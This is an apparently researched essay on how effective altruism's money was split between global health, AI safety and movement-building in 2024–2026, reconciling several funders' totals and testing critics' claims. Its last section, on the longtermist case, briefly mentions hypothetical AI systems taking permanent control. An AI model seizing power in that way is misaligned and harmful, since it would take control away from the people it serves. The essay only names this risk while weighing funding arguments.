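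The cuts strengthen the case for trying to influence governments. PEPFAR committed about $70 billion between 2004 and 2018, or $4.7 billion a year. A campaign that protected just over 1% of a budget that size for one year would preserve as much money as GiveWell's whole emergency response. If the campaign cost $5 million, it would need about a one-in-ten chance of success to break even, assuming the protected money did as much good per dollar as the $5 million would have done elsewhere. As with ICRIER, though, a donor would have to guess whether the chance of success was one in ten or one in a thousand, whereas the nets that $5 million buys can be counted.

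## How much money went to each cause

Organisations linked to effective altruism moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that roughly half of it went to global health and 30% to catastrophic risk. Jacobin counted only Coefficient Giving's published grants and found 58% going to long-term risk and 18% to global health. These figures are compatible because Moore surveyed a network of more than 70 organisations.

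### Whose money counts

The totals depend heavily on the method of counting. For example, Coefficient Giving supplied $212 million of the $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell supplied the other $64 million.

- **By funder**, $212 million belongs to Coefficient Giving and $64 million to GiveWell's donors.
- **By adviser**, all $276 million belongs to GiveWell, which researched and recommended the grant.
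- **By recipient**, all of it belongs to the Against Malaria Foundation, along with every other donation the charity receives, including those from people who have never heard of effective altruism.

Counting by funder makes AI look like the movement's main interest, because one foundation supplies so much of the money and gives so much of it to AI safety. Counting by adviser raises the share for global health, since everything GiveWell recommends is in that category. Counting by recipient would probably raise it further, because charities that distribute nets and medicine have many donors outside the movement, but nobody has managed a full count. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a tally on the movement's forum, suggested that funders missing from every tally might supply most of the money for the movement's favoured charities.

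Tallies also differ in which grants they count as part of the movement. Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025, but Moore includes only the roughly $180 million that went to charities an evaluator had recommended or funded. An earlier tally, *Historical EA funding data* (2022), leaves out about 20% of Open Philanthropy's grants because they went to areas such as criminal justice reform. Leaving out 20% raises every remaining cause's share of Open Philanthropy's grants by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%.

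### Why the totals disagree

Adding Coefficient Giving's total to GiveWell's counts some money twice. According to GiveWell, $128 million of Coefficient's money went into grants that GiveWell directed in its 2025 reporting year. The two totals add up to about $1.43 billion, or about $1.3 billion without the overlap. GiveWell also gave Coefficient $1.85 million that year for follow-ups to education trials.

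The overlap between GiveWell's and Coefficient's figures is easy to miss because GiveWell's reporting year runs from February to January. In January 2026, GiveWell approved $62.6 million for mosquito net campaigns in four Nigerian states. It counts that grant in 2025, as 15% of the money it directed that year, but Coefficient, which paid for the grant, lists it under 2026.

Totals based on commitments, like GiveWell's, make single years look larger or smaller than they were, because some grants run for several years and others depend on conditions the charity has not yet met. Coefficient recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Counting commitments will therefore make the 2026 total for AI safety very large, although some of the money is for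 later years.

Many grants also appear in public lists late or never. The *EA Grants Database*, the website where Jacobin got its figures, relies entirely on information that funders publish. In November 2025, Coefficient's public list may have been missing up to half of its catastrophic-risk spending for that year, according to a comment on *Historical EA funding data*. Some of those grants were waiting for publication, and others will never be published.

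GiveWell raised a record $616 million in its 2025 year, which donors intended for global health, and directed $427 million to programmes. It spent another $23 million on operating costs, so it took in about $166 million more than it directed and spent that year, or 27% of the money raised. GiveWell tries to start each year with enough to cover all of that year's grants, so most of what donors give in one year pays for grants in the next.

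### The record up to 2024

The 2022 tally found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which about 63% went to global health. 80,000 Hours estimated global health's share at 44% for 2019, but it included the grants that the tally left out and added guesses for undocumented donors. The two figures therefore don't show a trend.

FTX briefly shifted funding toward long-term causes in 2022, before it collapsed that November. In the first eight months of the year, the tally recorded $97 million from FTX for these causes, compared with $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which published its grants more slowly. The compiler expected animal welfare's share of funding to fall to about 5%, its lowest since 2015.

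The 2025 update first reported that the movement's grants had declined steadily since 2022, that AI and other long-term priorities were squeezing global health, and that this squeeze was "really taking effect this year". Its author combined several funders' lists, removed duplicates, adjusted for inflation and estimated the rest of 2025. GiveWell's list looked complete to the end of June, so the author doubled the total for the first half of the year.

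Readers soon found that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million in 2025, which was $155 million more than the author had estimated by doubling its first-half total. They also found that Coefficient's list was missing a large part of its AI and biosecurity grants. After correcting both problems and adding two funders, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, the author withdrew the conclusion that overall funding was falling. GiveWell eventually committed $418 million, even more than it had forecast. The doubled estimate was too low partly because GiveWell made many of its biggest grants late in the year.

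The more reliable comparison in that discussion is between 2022 and 2024. A reader calculated these changes from the update's inflation-adjusted data:

| Cause | Change in grants, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Global health | −9% |
| Long-term and existential risk | −13% |
| Animal welfare | −23% |
| The movement itself | −21% |
| Other | +23% |

Global health lost the most money because it started with the most. But it lost a smaller proportion of its funding than the other three main causes, so these data don't show money moving from health to AI before 2025.

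### Reconciling the figures for 2025

| Source | What it counts | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | Coefficient's grants in the EA Grants Database | $840 million | $150 million | $490 million |
| Coefficient Giving | All the money it directed | Over $1 billion | Over $400 million, including farm animals and other causes | – |
| Moore, Coefficient only | Coefficient's giving by cause | About $1 billion | About 35% | About 50% |
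| GiveWell | Grants and donations it directed | $427 million | All of it | None |
| Moore, whole network | Money moved by the network | About $2 billion | About 50% | About 30% |

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total at over $1 billion, at least $160 million more than Jacobin's figure. Efforts to avoid double counting may explain most of the gap. The 2025 update deleted Coefficient's copy of any grant that also appeared on GiveWell's list. If the database does the same, Coefficient's $128 million for GiveWell's recommendations is missing from the database's total. Restoring it would bring that total to $968 million, with 51% for long-term risk and 29% for global health, which is much closer to Moore's breakdown.

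The $400 million category covers what Coefficient Giving calls global health and wellbeing, which is broader than health. It includes campaigns to legalise more housing in California, efforts to improve conditions for chickens, and lobbying for European aid. It also includes work on lead, air quality and drug research, which does concern health. Jacobin's narrower category leaves out at least some of that health work, so estimates of Coefficient's health spending range from about $150 million to $350 million, depending on the definition.

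Jacobin is right that Coefficient spent more on long-term risk than on global health in 2025, and no reasonable correction reverses that. Its broader claim about where the movement's money goes is weaker because it leaves out GiveWell's other donors, who supplied about $300 million of the $427 million that GiveWell directed. Adding that $300 million to Jacobin's figures brings global health to $450 million, almost level with the $490 million for long-term risk. Restoring the $128 million as well would put global health ahead.

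Moore's estimate has the opposite bias. It credits GiveWell with about $490 million from donors other than Coefficient, which is close to what those donors gave but well above the $300 million GiveWell granted from their money. Using the $300 million lowers the network's total to about $1.8 billion. Health still has the largest share, at roughly 45%, compared with roughly 33% for catastrophic risk. Moore used an AI model to help sort the grants by cause and rounds heavily, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

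The rest of the network gives a smaller share of its money to catastrophic risk than its largest member does. Moore estimates that, excluding Coefficient and GiveWell, 40% goes to global health, 20% to catastrophic risk and 20% to climate change. One smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, does concentrate on AI. It allocated about $34 million in its 2025 round, equal to less than 2% of the network's total, and roughly $29 million of that, or 86%, went to AI.

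The growth in health donations also came mostly from the rich. Of the extra $240 million that donors gave through GiveWell in 2025, 87% came from people or foundations giving $1 million or more. GiveWell had 39 such donors that year, out of about 35,000.

### GiveWell's money outside its top charities

In 2025, 71% of the money GiveWell directed went to programmes other than its four top charities, the first time those other programmes had received a majority. Funding for the top charities fell from $302 million to $125 million, while funding for everything else rose from $95 million to $303 million.

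GiveWell attributes the shift to what its top charities needed that year and says its opinion of them has not changed. The largest item in the "other" category, $63 million for mosquito nets from Malaria Consortium, supports this explanation. Malaria Consortium has top-charity status for its seasonal medicine but not for its nets, so its nets count as "other" even though similar nets from the Against Malaria Foundation count as top-charity spending. Counting that $63 million as top-charity spending would cut the 71% to 56%.

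Need is only part of the reason. GiveWell has also deliberately widened its search, and in 2025 it began funding family planning and expanded its team for programmes it had not traditionally studied. Donors who assume their money goes only to the four best-tested programmes may therefore be mistaken, particularly if they give to GiveWell's unrestricted or all-grants funds. But nearly all the money still paid for health, nutrition or research on them, so the 71% doesn't support the claim that donations had moved to AI. The top charities' share may well recover in 2026, since the Congolese net grant alone is more than twice what all four received in 2025.

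### The turn of 2026

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. GiveWell (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons for the increase. Coefficient expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from new donors. If others will soon fund the cheapest ways to save lives, it makes sense to fund as many of them as possible now. Charities also need time to hire staff and plan before they can use larger sums. And if advanced AI goes well, it may make the world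 so much richer that poor countries need less charity later.

The extra spending required Coefficient to halve its bar for health and wellbeing grants. A health programme now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for up to $100, whereas the limit had been about $50. Coefficient estimates that its new bar equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's cash benchmark. GiveWell's own bar is 6 times the benchmark, and in July that difference suggested there was still room to give GiveWell more money.

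Coefficient called the $1 billion for 2026 "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". On 30 November it committed another $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's general grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The commitments for the three years total $4.5 billion.

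The grants have come more slowly than these promises. By 30 November 2026, Coefficient had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations that year, worth $373 million, which left nearly two-thirds of the year's $1 billion still to be granted. GiveWell has been finding larger recipients. Gavi (2026), the international vaccine alliance, announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for malaria vaccines, and the Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announced an initial $55 million for African countries.

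AI spending grew even faster from a lower base. By September, Coefficient's AI giving was on track to triple in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), although its chief executive had warned in March that it might not rise dramatically that year. The next table compares these grants with all the money GiveWell directs, regardless of who provides it.

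| Year | GiveWell, all donors | Coefficient, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient, biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $397 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $427 million | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | About $1 billion expected | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

In 2024 GiveWell directed twice as much as Coefficient spent on AI and biosecurity together. The two amounts were almost equal in 2025, and the forecasts put AI and biosecurity slightly ahead in 2026. The table leaves out Coefficient's health grants that GiveWell did not recommend, so it understates the total for health. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, almost as much as it granted on GiveWell's advice in the first eleven months of the year.

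Double counting will become a bigger problem from 2027. Coefficient has usually paid charities directly on GiveWell's advice, but it will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will then make the grants. The same money could appear once as Coefficient's grant to GiveWell and again as GiveWell's grants to malaria programmes, and checking the two lists for identical grants won't reveal the overlap.

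Coefficient has also started some health projects without GiveWell. One is a $165 million fund, launched with other donors, to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep as foreign aid shrinks (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The fund plans to grant at least $130 million over three years, or a little over $40 million a year.

### What Anthropic's staff might give

IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) predicts that AI fortunes worth billions of dollars will produce a new generation of donors. People in the movement expect the same, mainly because of Anthropic. Its listing in November valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin.

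Up to $156 billion could flow from the company into philanthropy, but the estimate doesn't show which causes will benefit. Moore reports that Dario Amodei pledged as a student to give 10% of his income through Giving What We Can. Others among the newly wealthy have given to GiveWell for years, or are working with advisers such as Coefficient on animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk. Moore stresses that nobody knows when the money will arrive, or whether its owners will spend it according to effective altruist principles.

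An influx on this scale could raise health funding while reducing health's share of the total. If donors gave away 1% of the $156 billion each year and put a fifth of that into global health, health would gain about $300 million a year. But on the network's 2025 figures, its share would fall from about 50% to 37%. Critics could accurately cite the smaller share, and defenders could accurately cite the increase in funding.

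Some of the growth in health grants already depends on this expectation. Coefficient admits that much of the future funding it expects relies on "extremely volatile assets" and may never appear. If AI shares collapsed, it would have spent heavily to prepare charities for donors who never came, although the people who had received nets and vaccines would still have benefited. Money from AI can also go directly to global health. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity will receive shares from investments Coefficient made for a different cause.

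### Whether the money has left global health

The claim is true of Coefficient Giving in 2025 when measured by share of money. About half of its money went to catastrophic risk, and between a sixth and a third went to global health. The claim is also partly true of the whole network, where the share for catastrophic risk rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Excluding Coefficient, however, the share for global health rose from about 60% to 70%.

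Whether GiveWell's funding has grown in dollars depends on the starting year. GiveWell, the movement's best-known health funder, reported directing over $500 million in 2021 and $427 million in 2025, a fall of about 15% before inflation. If it grants $1 billion in 2026 as expected, the total will be about twice the 2021 figure.

Coefficient did not cut health grants to increase its AI spending in 2025. Its total spending rose by about $350 million that year, on Moore's figures, which was enough to cover the $218 million increase for AI and biosecurity. But the new money could have gone to health, and Coefficient's chief executive acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". At roughly $5,000 per life saved, the $416 million that Coefficient spent on AI and biosecurity in 2025 could have saved up to about 83,000 people, nearly as many as GiveWell expects to save with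 all the money it directed that year.

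## Spending on think tanks, policy work and the movement itself

Critics who say effective altruism has turned inward usually mean a mix of grants to think tanks, fellowships, housing campaigns, conferences and career advisers. The share of this money that goes to the movement's own members ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the grant. Most of the grants in the table come from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

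| Recipient | Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Research on technology and national security | $55M in 2019; $8M and $38.9M in 2021 | $101.9M |
| RAND Corporation | Research and training on AI and biosecurity policy | Six gifts | $41.0M |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Building the movement | $23.2M and $9.0M | $32.1M |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue in Oxford | Two grants in 2021 | $23.2M |
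| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Placing technology experts in government | One grant in 2023 | $11.8M |
| Institute for Progress | Research on science and immigration policy | $2.2M in 2021; $9.3M in 2023 | $11.6M |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarships and a summer programme for students | Three grants | $8.8M |

### Where the grants went

CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that good advice will help governments make better decisions about AI. CSET's website puts the last of Open Philanthropy's three grants at $42 million, slightly more than the funder's own figure. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. He later worked in the White House and then became president of RAND, a much older policy institute. Open Philanthropy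 began funding RAND too.

Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how RAND would spend the money. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity. Good Ventures lists $6 million for a technology and security centre in August 2024, and its entries for 2024 and 2025 also include gifts of $2.5 million.

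Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for Progress, then a new think tank, an initial $2.2 million (*Institute for Progress — Policy Research*) and later added $9.3 million over three years (*Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)*). Related work now falls under a fund for housing and economic growth in rich countries, whose interests include clean-energy infrastructure and clinical trial reform, according to Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth*.

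Horizon trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The $11.8 million figure comes from US tax filings compiled by Granted AI. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also ran a similar fellowship under its own name, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the 2022 cohort at $2.9 million.

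Some grants go towards building the movement itself. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $23.2 million, and its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support* records another $9 million in May 2024. Its database lists three grants to the Atlas Fellowship. Open Philanthropy also paid for an office in Harvard Square with space for about 50 people from organisations affiliated with the movement.

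### Testing the self-funding charge

Jacobin describes the movement as a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. It points out that Manifund, one of the movement's fundraising bodies, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after FTX collapsed. But the $490 million that Jacobin cites for long-term risk is the total for that cause, so readers can't tell from it who runs the organisations that received the money.

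One page of Open Philanthropy's database, from around mid-2025, lists 25 grants worth $17.8 million. Universities and medical schools received 12 of them and 62% of the money, for projects such as a tuberculosis test and research on hepatitis B in marmosets. Four grants, worth 5% of the total, fell into the two categories that cover movement-building. They paid for a Korean branch of the Against Malaria Foundation, an AI safety conference, and university programmes in Chicago and at Stanford. The page isn't a random sample, and its largest grant is $2.6 million, so it leaves out the big grants that dominate the yearly total.

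Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, of which $157 million went to technical safety, according to the chief executive's letter. If the two figures use the same definitions, fieldbuilding received at most the remaining $194 million, just under a fifth of everything Coefficient gave that year. The fund for charitable fundraising and careers is much smaller and has granted a little over $30 million since 2022.

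Of the $230 million in the first table, 28% went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Wytham Abbey and the Atlas Fellowship. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny, who has led both CSET and RAND, broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. Counting CSET and RAND as movement organisations for that reason raises the share to 90%. That seems too broad for RAND, which existed for decades before the movement did. The table covers the seven recipients that critics talk about, so neither percentage describes Coefficient's grants as a whole.

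Jacobin's claims about personal connections are better supported. One of CSET's founding staff came from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress to run its public policy work, including the fund that covers the institute's field. Justin Sandefur, who defended PEPFAR against the economists, now leads Coefficient's fund for growth in poorer countries. Asterisk, which published the longer version of his argument, received $1.1 million from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive discloses in his letter that his wife works for MATS, an AI safety training programme that Coefficient supports.

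Coefficient also helps create organisations that it then funds. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the movement's forum, lists this among the ways Coefficient's staff find grants. A small field will always have some overlap of this kind, and hiring people who know the subject is reasonable. The danger is that the people best placed to notice a weak grant often depend on the same funder for their next job or grant.

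Jacobin's headline claim that effective altruism is "just funding itself" is an exaggeration if it refers to movement-building, which received at most a fifth of Coefficient's 2025 funding. It is a fair criticism of how few people decide where the money goes.

### Influence without accountability

US officials and their allies object more to the network's power over AI policy than to its insularity. Sacks calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gyauch-Lewis, a critic from the left, objects to the power of an "antisocial oligarchy" in Silicon Valley. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI, which those offices might regulate.

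When Open Philanthropy explained its first CSET grant in 2019, it listed premature regulation of AI as one of the ways the grant could do harm. That doesn't fit the officials' account very well, since a funder that wanted regulation regardless of the consequences would be unlikely to raise that concern. Open Philanthropy's views may have changed since then.

The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. Voters can't remove a foundation's staff, and nobody outside has to approve a grant. A typical AI or biosecurity grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Other private foundations also answer only to their donors, and many try to influence policy, so the criticism applies to them as well as to effective altruism.

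### Hits-based giving and the arithmetic of a policy grant

Coefficient Giving defends risky grants with what it calls hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes should make up for the rest. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* treats a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return as being as acceptable as a near-certain 3,000-fold return, since both have the same expected value. A funder that made 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, would still have about a one-in-eight chance of no successes. This makes the approach difficult to criticise from outside, because it takes years to distinguish a bad portfolio from an unlucky one.

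These returns are measured in Coefficient dollars. One Coefficient dollar is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and Coefficient values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of them. Its old bar of $50 per healthy year was a return of about 2,000 Coefficient dollars per dollar spent, and its current bar is about 1,000.

Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula, which for a policy grant becomes:

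return = (V × p × t) ÷ c

- V: the yearly value of the change, counting only the funder's share of the credit
- p: the probability of success that the grant adds
- t: the number of years by which the grant brings the change forward
- c: the cost

The third term is included because most good policies would probably be adopted eventually anyway. Hickman assumes five years by default, and fewer when other people are already working on the problem.

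The second term is easy to overstate. If a bill has a 40% chance of passing without a campaign and 50% with it, the campaign adds 10 percentage points. Using the full 50% would make the estimate five times too high, unless a shorter assumed speed-up or a smaller share of the credit offset the error.

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) works through the example of a real $350,000 grant to develop a method for detecting lead in paint with a handheld scanner. For the grant to succeed, regulators would have to accept the method, governments use it, and manufacturers then sell less leaded paint.

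1. Lead does about $2.3 trillion of harm a year in poorer countries, in Coefficient dollars.
2. Paint causes 5% of that, and countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the method.
3. In those countries, the method would remove 32% of the harm from paint. Together with the previous step, this comes to 0.32% of all the harm from lead, or about $7.3 billion a year.
4. The scanner's development deserves 10% of the credit, and Coefficient deserves 80% of that, which leaves $584 million a year.
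5. The method has a 50% chance of validation, and the grant brings it forward by eight years.

Multiplying $584 million by 0.5 and 8 and dividing by the cost gives a return of about 6,700, which Coefficient rounds to 6,500. Only the probability changes in the next table.

| Probability of success | Return per dollar | Cost of a healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 6,700 | $15 |
| 5% | about 670 | $150 |
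| 0.5% | about 67 | $1,500 |

A tenfold drop in the probability would turn an excellent grant into one that Coefficient would reject under either the old bar or the new one. Coefficient reports that the grant still clears the old bar when any single input is at the pessimistic end of its range. But the return also falls tenfold if the chance of validation, the number of countries, the reduction in leaded paint and the scanner's share of the credit are all at their low ends. That combination is unlikely, but such errors can occur together, for example if staff are generally too hopeful about governments.

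The timing is just as uncertain. In the same document, Coefficient revisits a grant for testing statins against tuberculosis. A little over a year after making the grant, staff thought they should have assumed a speed-up of about three years instead of one, which by itself triples the estimate.

For a think tank, the value of the change is also a guess. Clancy estimates in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* that making American technological progress 5% faster for one year would be worth $1.2 trillion. Clancy runs Coefficient's growth fund, which uses a similar method for its grants (Coefficient Giving, *What Is Progress Worth?*, 2026). At Coefficient's own values for income and health, the same boost is worth about $600 billion.

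If a reform made progress 0.1% faster, so that income per head grew by 2.002% a year instead of 2%, it would be worth about $12 billion for every year it was in force. The $9.3 million for the Institute for Progress would need about a one-in-six chance of bringing such a reform forward by five years to reach a return of 1,000. As with the advice to Tamil Nadu, the effect of even a complete success would be too small to detect in the growth figures.

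Coefficient checks some of its guesses. An internal review of about 1,000 staff predictions found that events staff considered about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time, which is good forecasting. But these predictions concern whether something happened, and a funder can't observe whether it would have happened without the grant. Small probabilities are also very hard to test. If 300 grants each have a 1% chance of success, about three should succeed. If the true chance is 0.1%, most likely none will, and it could take a decade of grants to distinguish the two cases.

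The CSET page contains no such calculation. It lists reasons, risks and three goals: to assess technology in other countries, write briefings and prepare people for policy jobs. CSET could meet all three goals without improving any decisions.

### Housing laws, AI laws and fellows

In American policy, Coefficient takes most pride in its work on housing. The Coefficient Giving letter names its grantees as leaders in winning City of Yes, which loosened New York City's zoning rules in 2024, and SB 79, a 2025 California law that allows denser building near public transport. Coefficient expects the two measures to enable hundreds of thousands of new homes. The chief executive recalls that in the early and mid-2010s many academics already blamed zoning for high rents, but hardly anyone was organising against it. His small grants to groups such as California YIMBY were enough to make Coefficient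 the new movement's biggest funder.

The grants were plausibly a hit, since the money came early and the field was nearly empty. But only the funder, Coefficient, says that its grants helped pass the laws. Olvera repeats the claim that it was the first big funder, but cites Coefficient for it. High rents were also giving politicians in both places a strong reason to act, and nobody has estimated how much later the laws would have passed without the grants. The benefit to tenants is still a forecast, because it depends on homes being built under the new laws.

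The evidence is weaker for AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. People connected with effective altruism campaigned for such laws. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then appointed a panel of experts whose report shaped SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Any of these could have mattered more than the grants. Coefficient's letter does not include either law in its list of biggest wins.

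The main reported result of the Horizon fellowships is that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it is not a neutral judge. A fellow who stays in government may or may not improve any policy. People who apply for a fellowship in Washington also mostly want a career there already, so a fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

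MATS began as a student side project with five fellows and a $250,000 grant in 2019, and now trains about 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure is limited evidence of the program's effect, because MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants and many of those it accepts would probably have entered the field anyway.

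### Money raised per dollar

Fundraising has the most measurable results of any part of movement-building. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that the giving organisations in one fund's portfolio moved about $300 million in 2025, with an average return of $5 to $6 per dollar spent. Most of that money goes to cost-effective global health charities, so a grant that Jacobin could count as the movement funding itself may end up paying for bed nets.

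Ten newer grantees, chosen from about 40 applicants, moved about $14 million of the total. Coefficient estimates their return at about 5, after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for donations that people would have made anyway. The rest of the portfolio moved the other $286 million, some of which GiveWell or other advisers probably also count in their totals.

The second adjustment decides the result, as a group that Coefficient calls Giving Ground shows. (The name is a pseudonym.) It spent about $300,000 and raised $800,000 for GiveWell's top charities. In a survey, 15% of the money came from donors who already knew about effective giving, so Coefficient deducted 15% and divided by the cost:

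($800,000 × 0.85) ÷ $300,000 = 2.27

The bar for such groups is 2. This assumes that everyone who had not heard of effective giving would have given nothing to these charities, and that everyone who had would have given the same amount regardless. The group falls below the bar if donors would have given just over a quarter of the money anyway, and it costs more than it adds in donations if they would have given two-thirds.

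Founders Pledge, in an investigation of such multipliers, warned that its own rough estimates could be off by a factor of 2 to 3. If Coefficient's average of 5 to 6 were three times too high, the true figure would be just under 2. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations* (Whitfield, 2025) offers a common method for estimating how much money a group really adds, but each group would be applying it to itself. Coefficient plans to commission research on the question, but for now the 5 to 6 is its own figure, based largely on what its grantees report.

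Career advice is even harder to evaluate. Coefficient says its grantees exceeded expectations for career changes in 2025, but it has not published the numbers. It also lists how much to value different kinds of career change among its open questions.

### Wytham Abbey

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling £17.3 million to the Effective Ventures Foundation to buy, renovate and run a large old house as a conference venue. The house is the movement's most ridiculed purchase, and its funding is one of the few such grants that Open Philanthropy evaluated and then stopped. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* compares the house to venues that other foundations support, and records an agreement to examine its cost-effectiveness and consider selling it if it did worse than the alternatives.

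Max Daniel, who did most of the work on that evaluation, recommended ending the funding and selling the house. According to *Guy Raveh's Quick takes*, Effective Ventures bought the house for just under £15 million and sold it for £5.95 million. *The sad decline of effective altruism* calls this kind of spending "luxury effective altruism".

The sale of the house returned about a third of the grants, although defenders of the purchase had originally argued that most of the money would come back because a house is an asset. The remaining £11.4 million, or roughly $15 million at the exchange rate Good Ventures used, could have saved about 2,800 lives at GiveWell's average cost for malaria nets. Some of it paid for conferences that may have done some good, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

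A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* objected that the sale was public relations and had no cost-effectiveness analysis behind it. Daniel's evaluation counts against the claim that there was no analysis. Public relations may still have been part of the reason for the sale, since a venue that embarrasses the movement is also less useful to it.

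## Longtermist and AI safety spending without a measurable outcome

The results of a grant to prevent human extinction can't be measured the way Open Philanthropy could measure its grants' losses when Effective Ventures sold Wytham Abbey. Such a grant succeeds if humanity survives, and in any given year humanity would probably have survived without it. According to Jacobin, Coefficient Giving put $490 million into long-term risks in 2025, mostly for AI safety. Defenders of such grants usually argue from expected value that even a tiny cut in the chance of a catastrophe is worth a great deal if the catastrophe would destroy the whole future.

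### From future lives to expected value

The fullest version of the argument is by Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, including where to give money, effects a century or more away matter most. The argument has four premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives a century, 100 trillion people are still to come. If it settles other star systems, there could be vastly more.
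2. Those lives matter as much as present ones, and it is good that they come to exist.
3. Extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it doesn't fade with time. The same goes for preventing a badly designed AI, or a dictator armed with one, from taking control for good.
4. Money spent now can lower the chance of such an outcome, at least slightly.

The expected number of lives saved is then the cut in risk multiplied by the number of future lives.

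Greaves and MacAskill need figures for the fourth premise. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from human-level AI was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill assume a risk of only 0.1% this century, and they assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove one hundredth of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. They compare this with two other ways of reducing risk, and with malaria nets at $4,000 per life saved. The table gives lives saved per $100.

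| Spending | If a trillion trillion lives are to come | If a million trillion | If 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Asteroids are the best understood of these risks, since astronomers can count them and calculate their paths. But asteroid detection does more good per dollar than bed nets only if an extremely large number of people will live in the future. If that number is 100 trillion, nets do about 800 times as much good as asteroid detection, while AI safety is still estimated to do 4,000 times as much good as nets. AI safety gets most of the money but has the least evidence behind its figures, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative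 evidence supports them.

The second premise is also disputed, because on some ethical views extinction harms the people who die but not those who never come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover could leave a large population living badly, which is bad on almost any view. This reply helps the case for AI safety more than the case for preventing pandemics.

### Persistent risk and a smaller population

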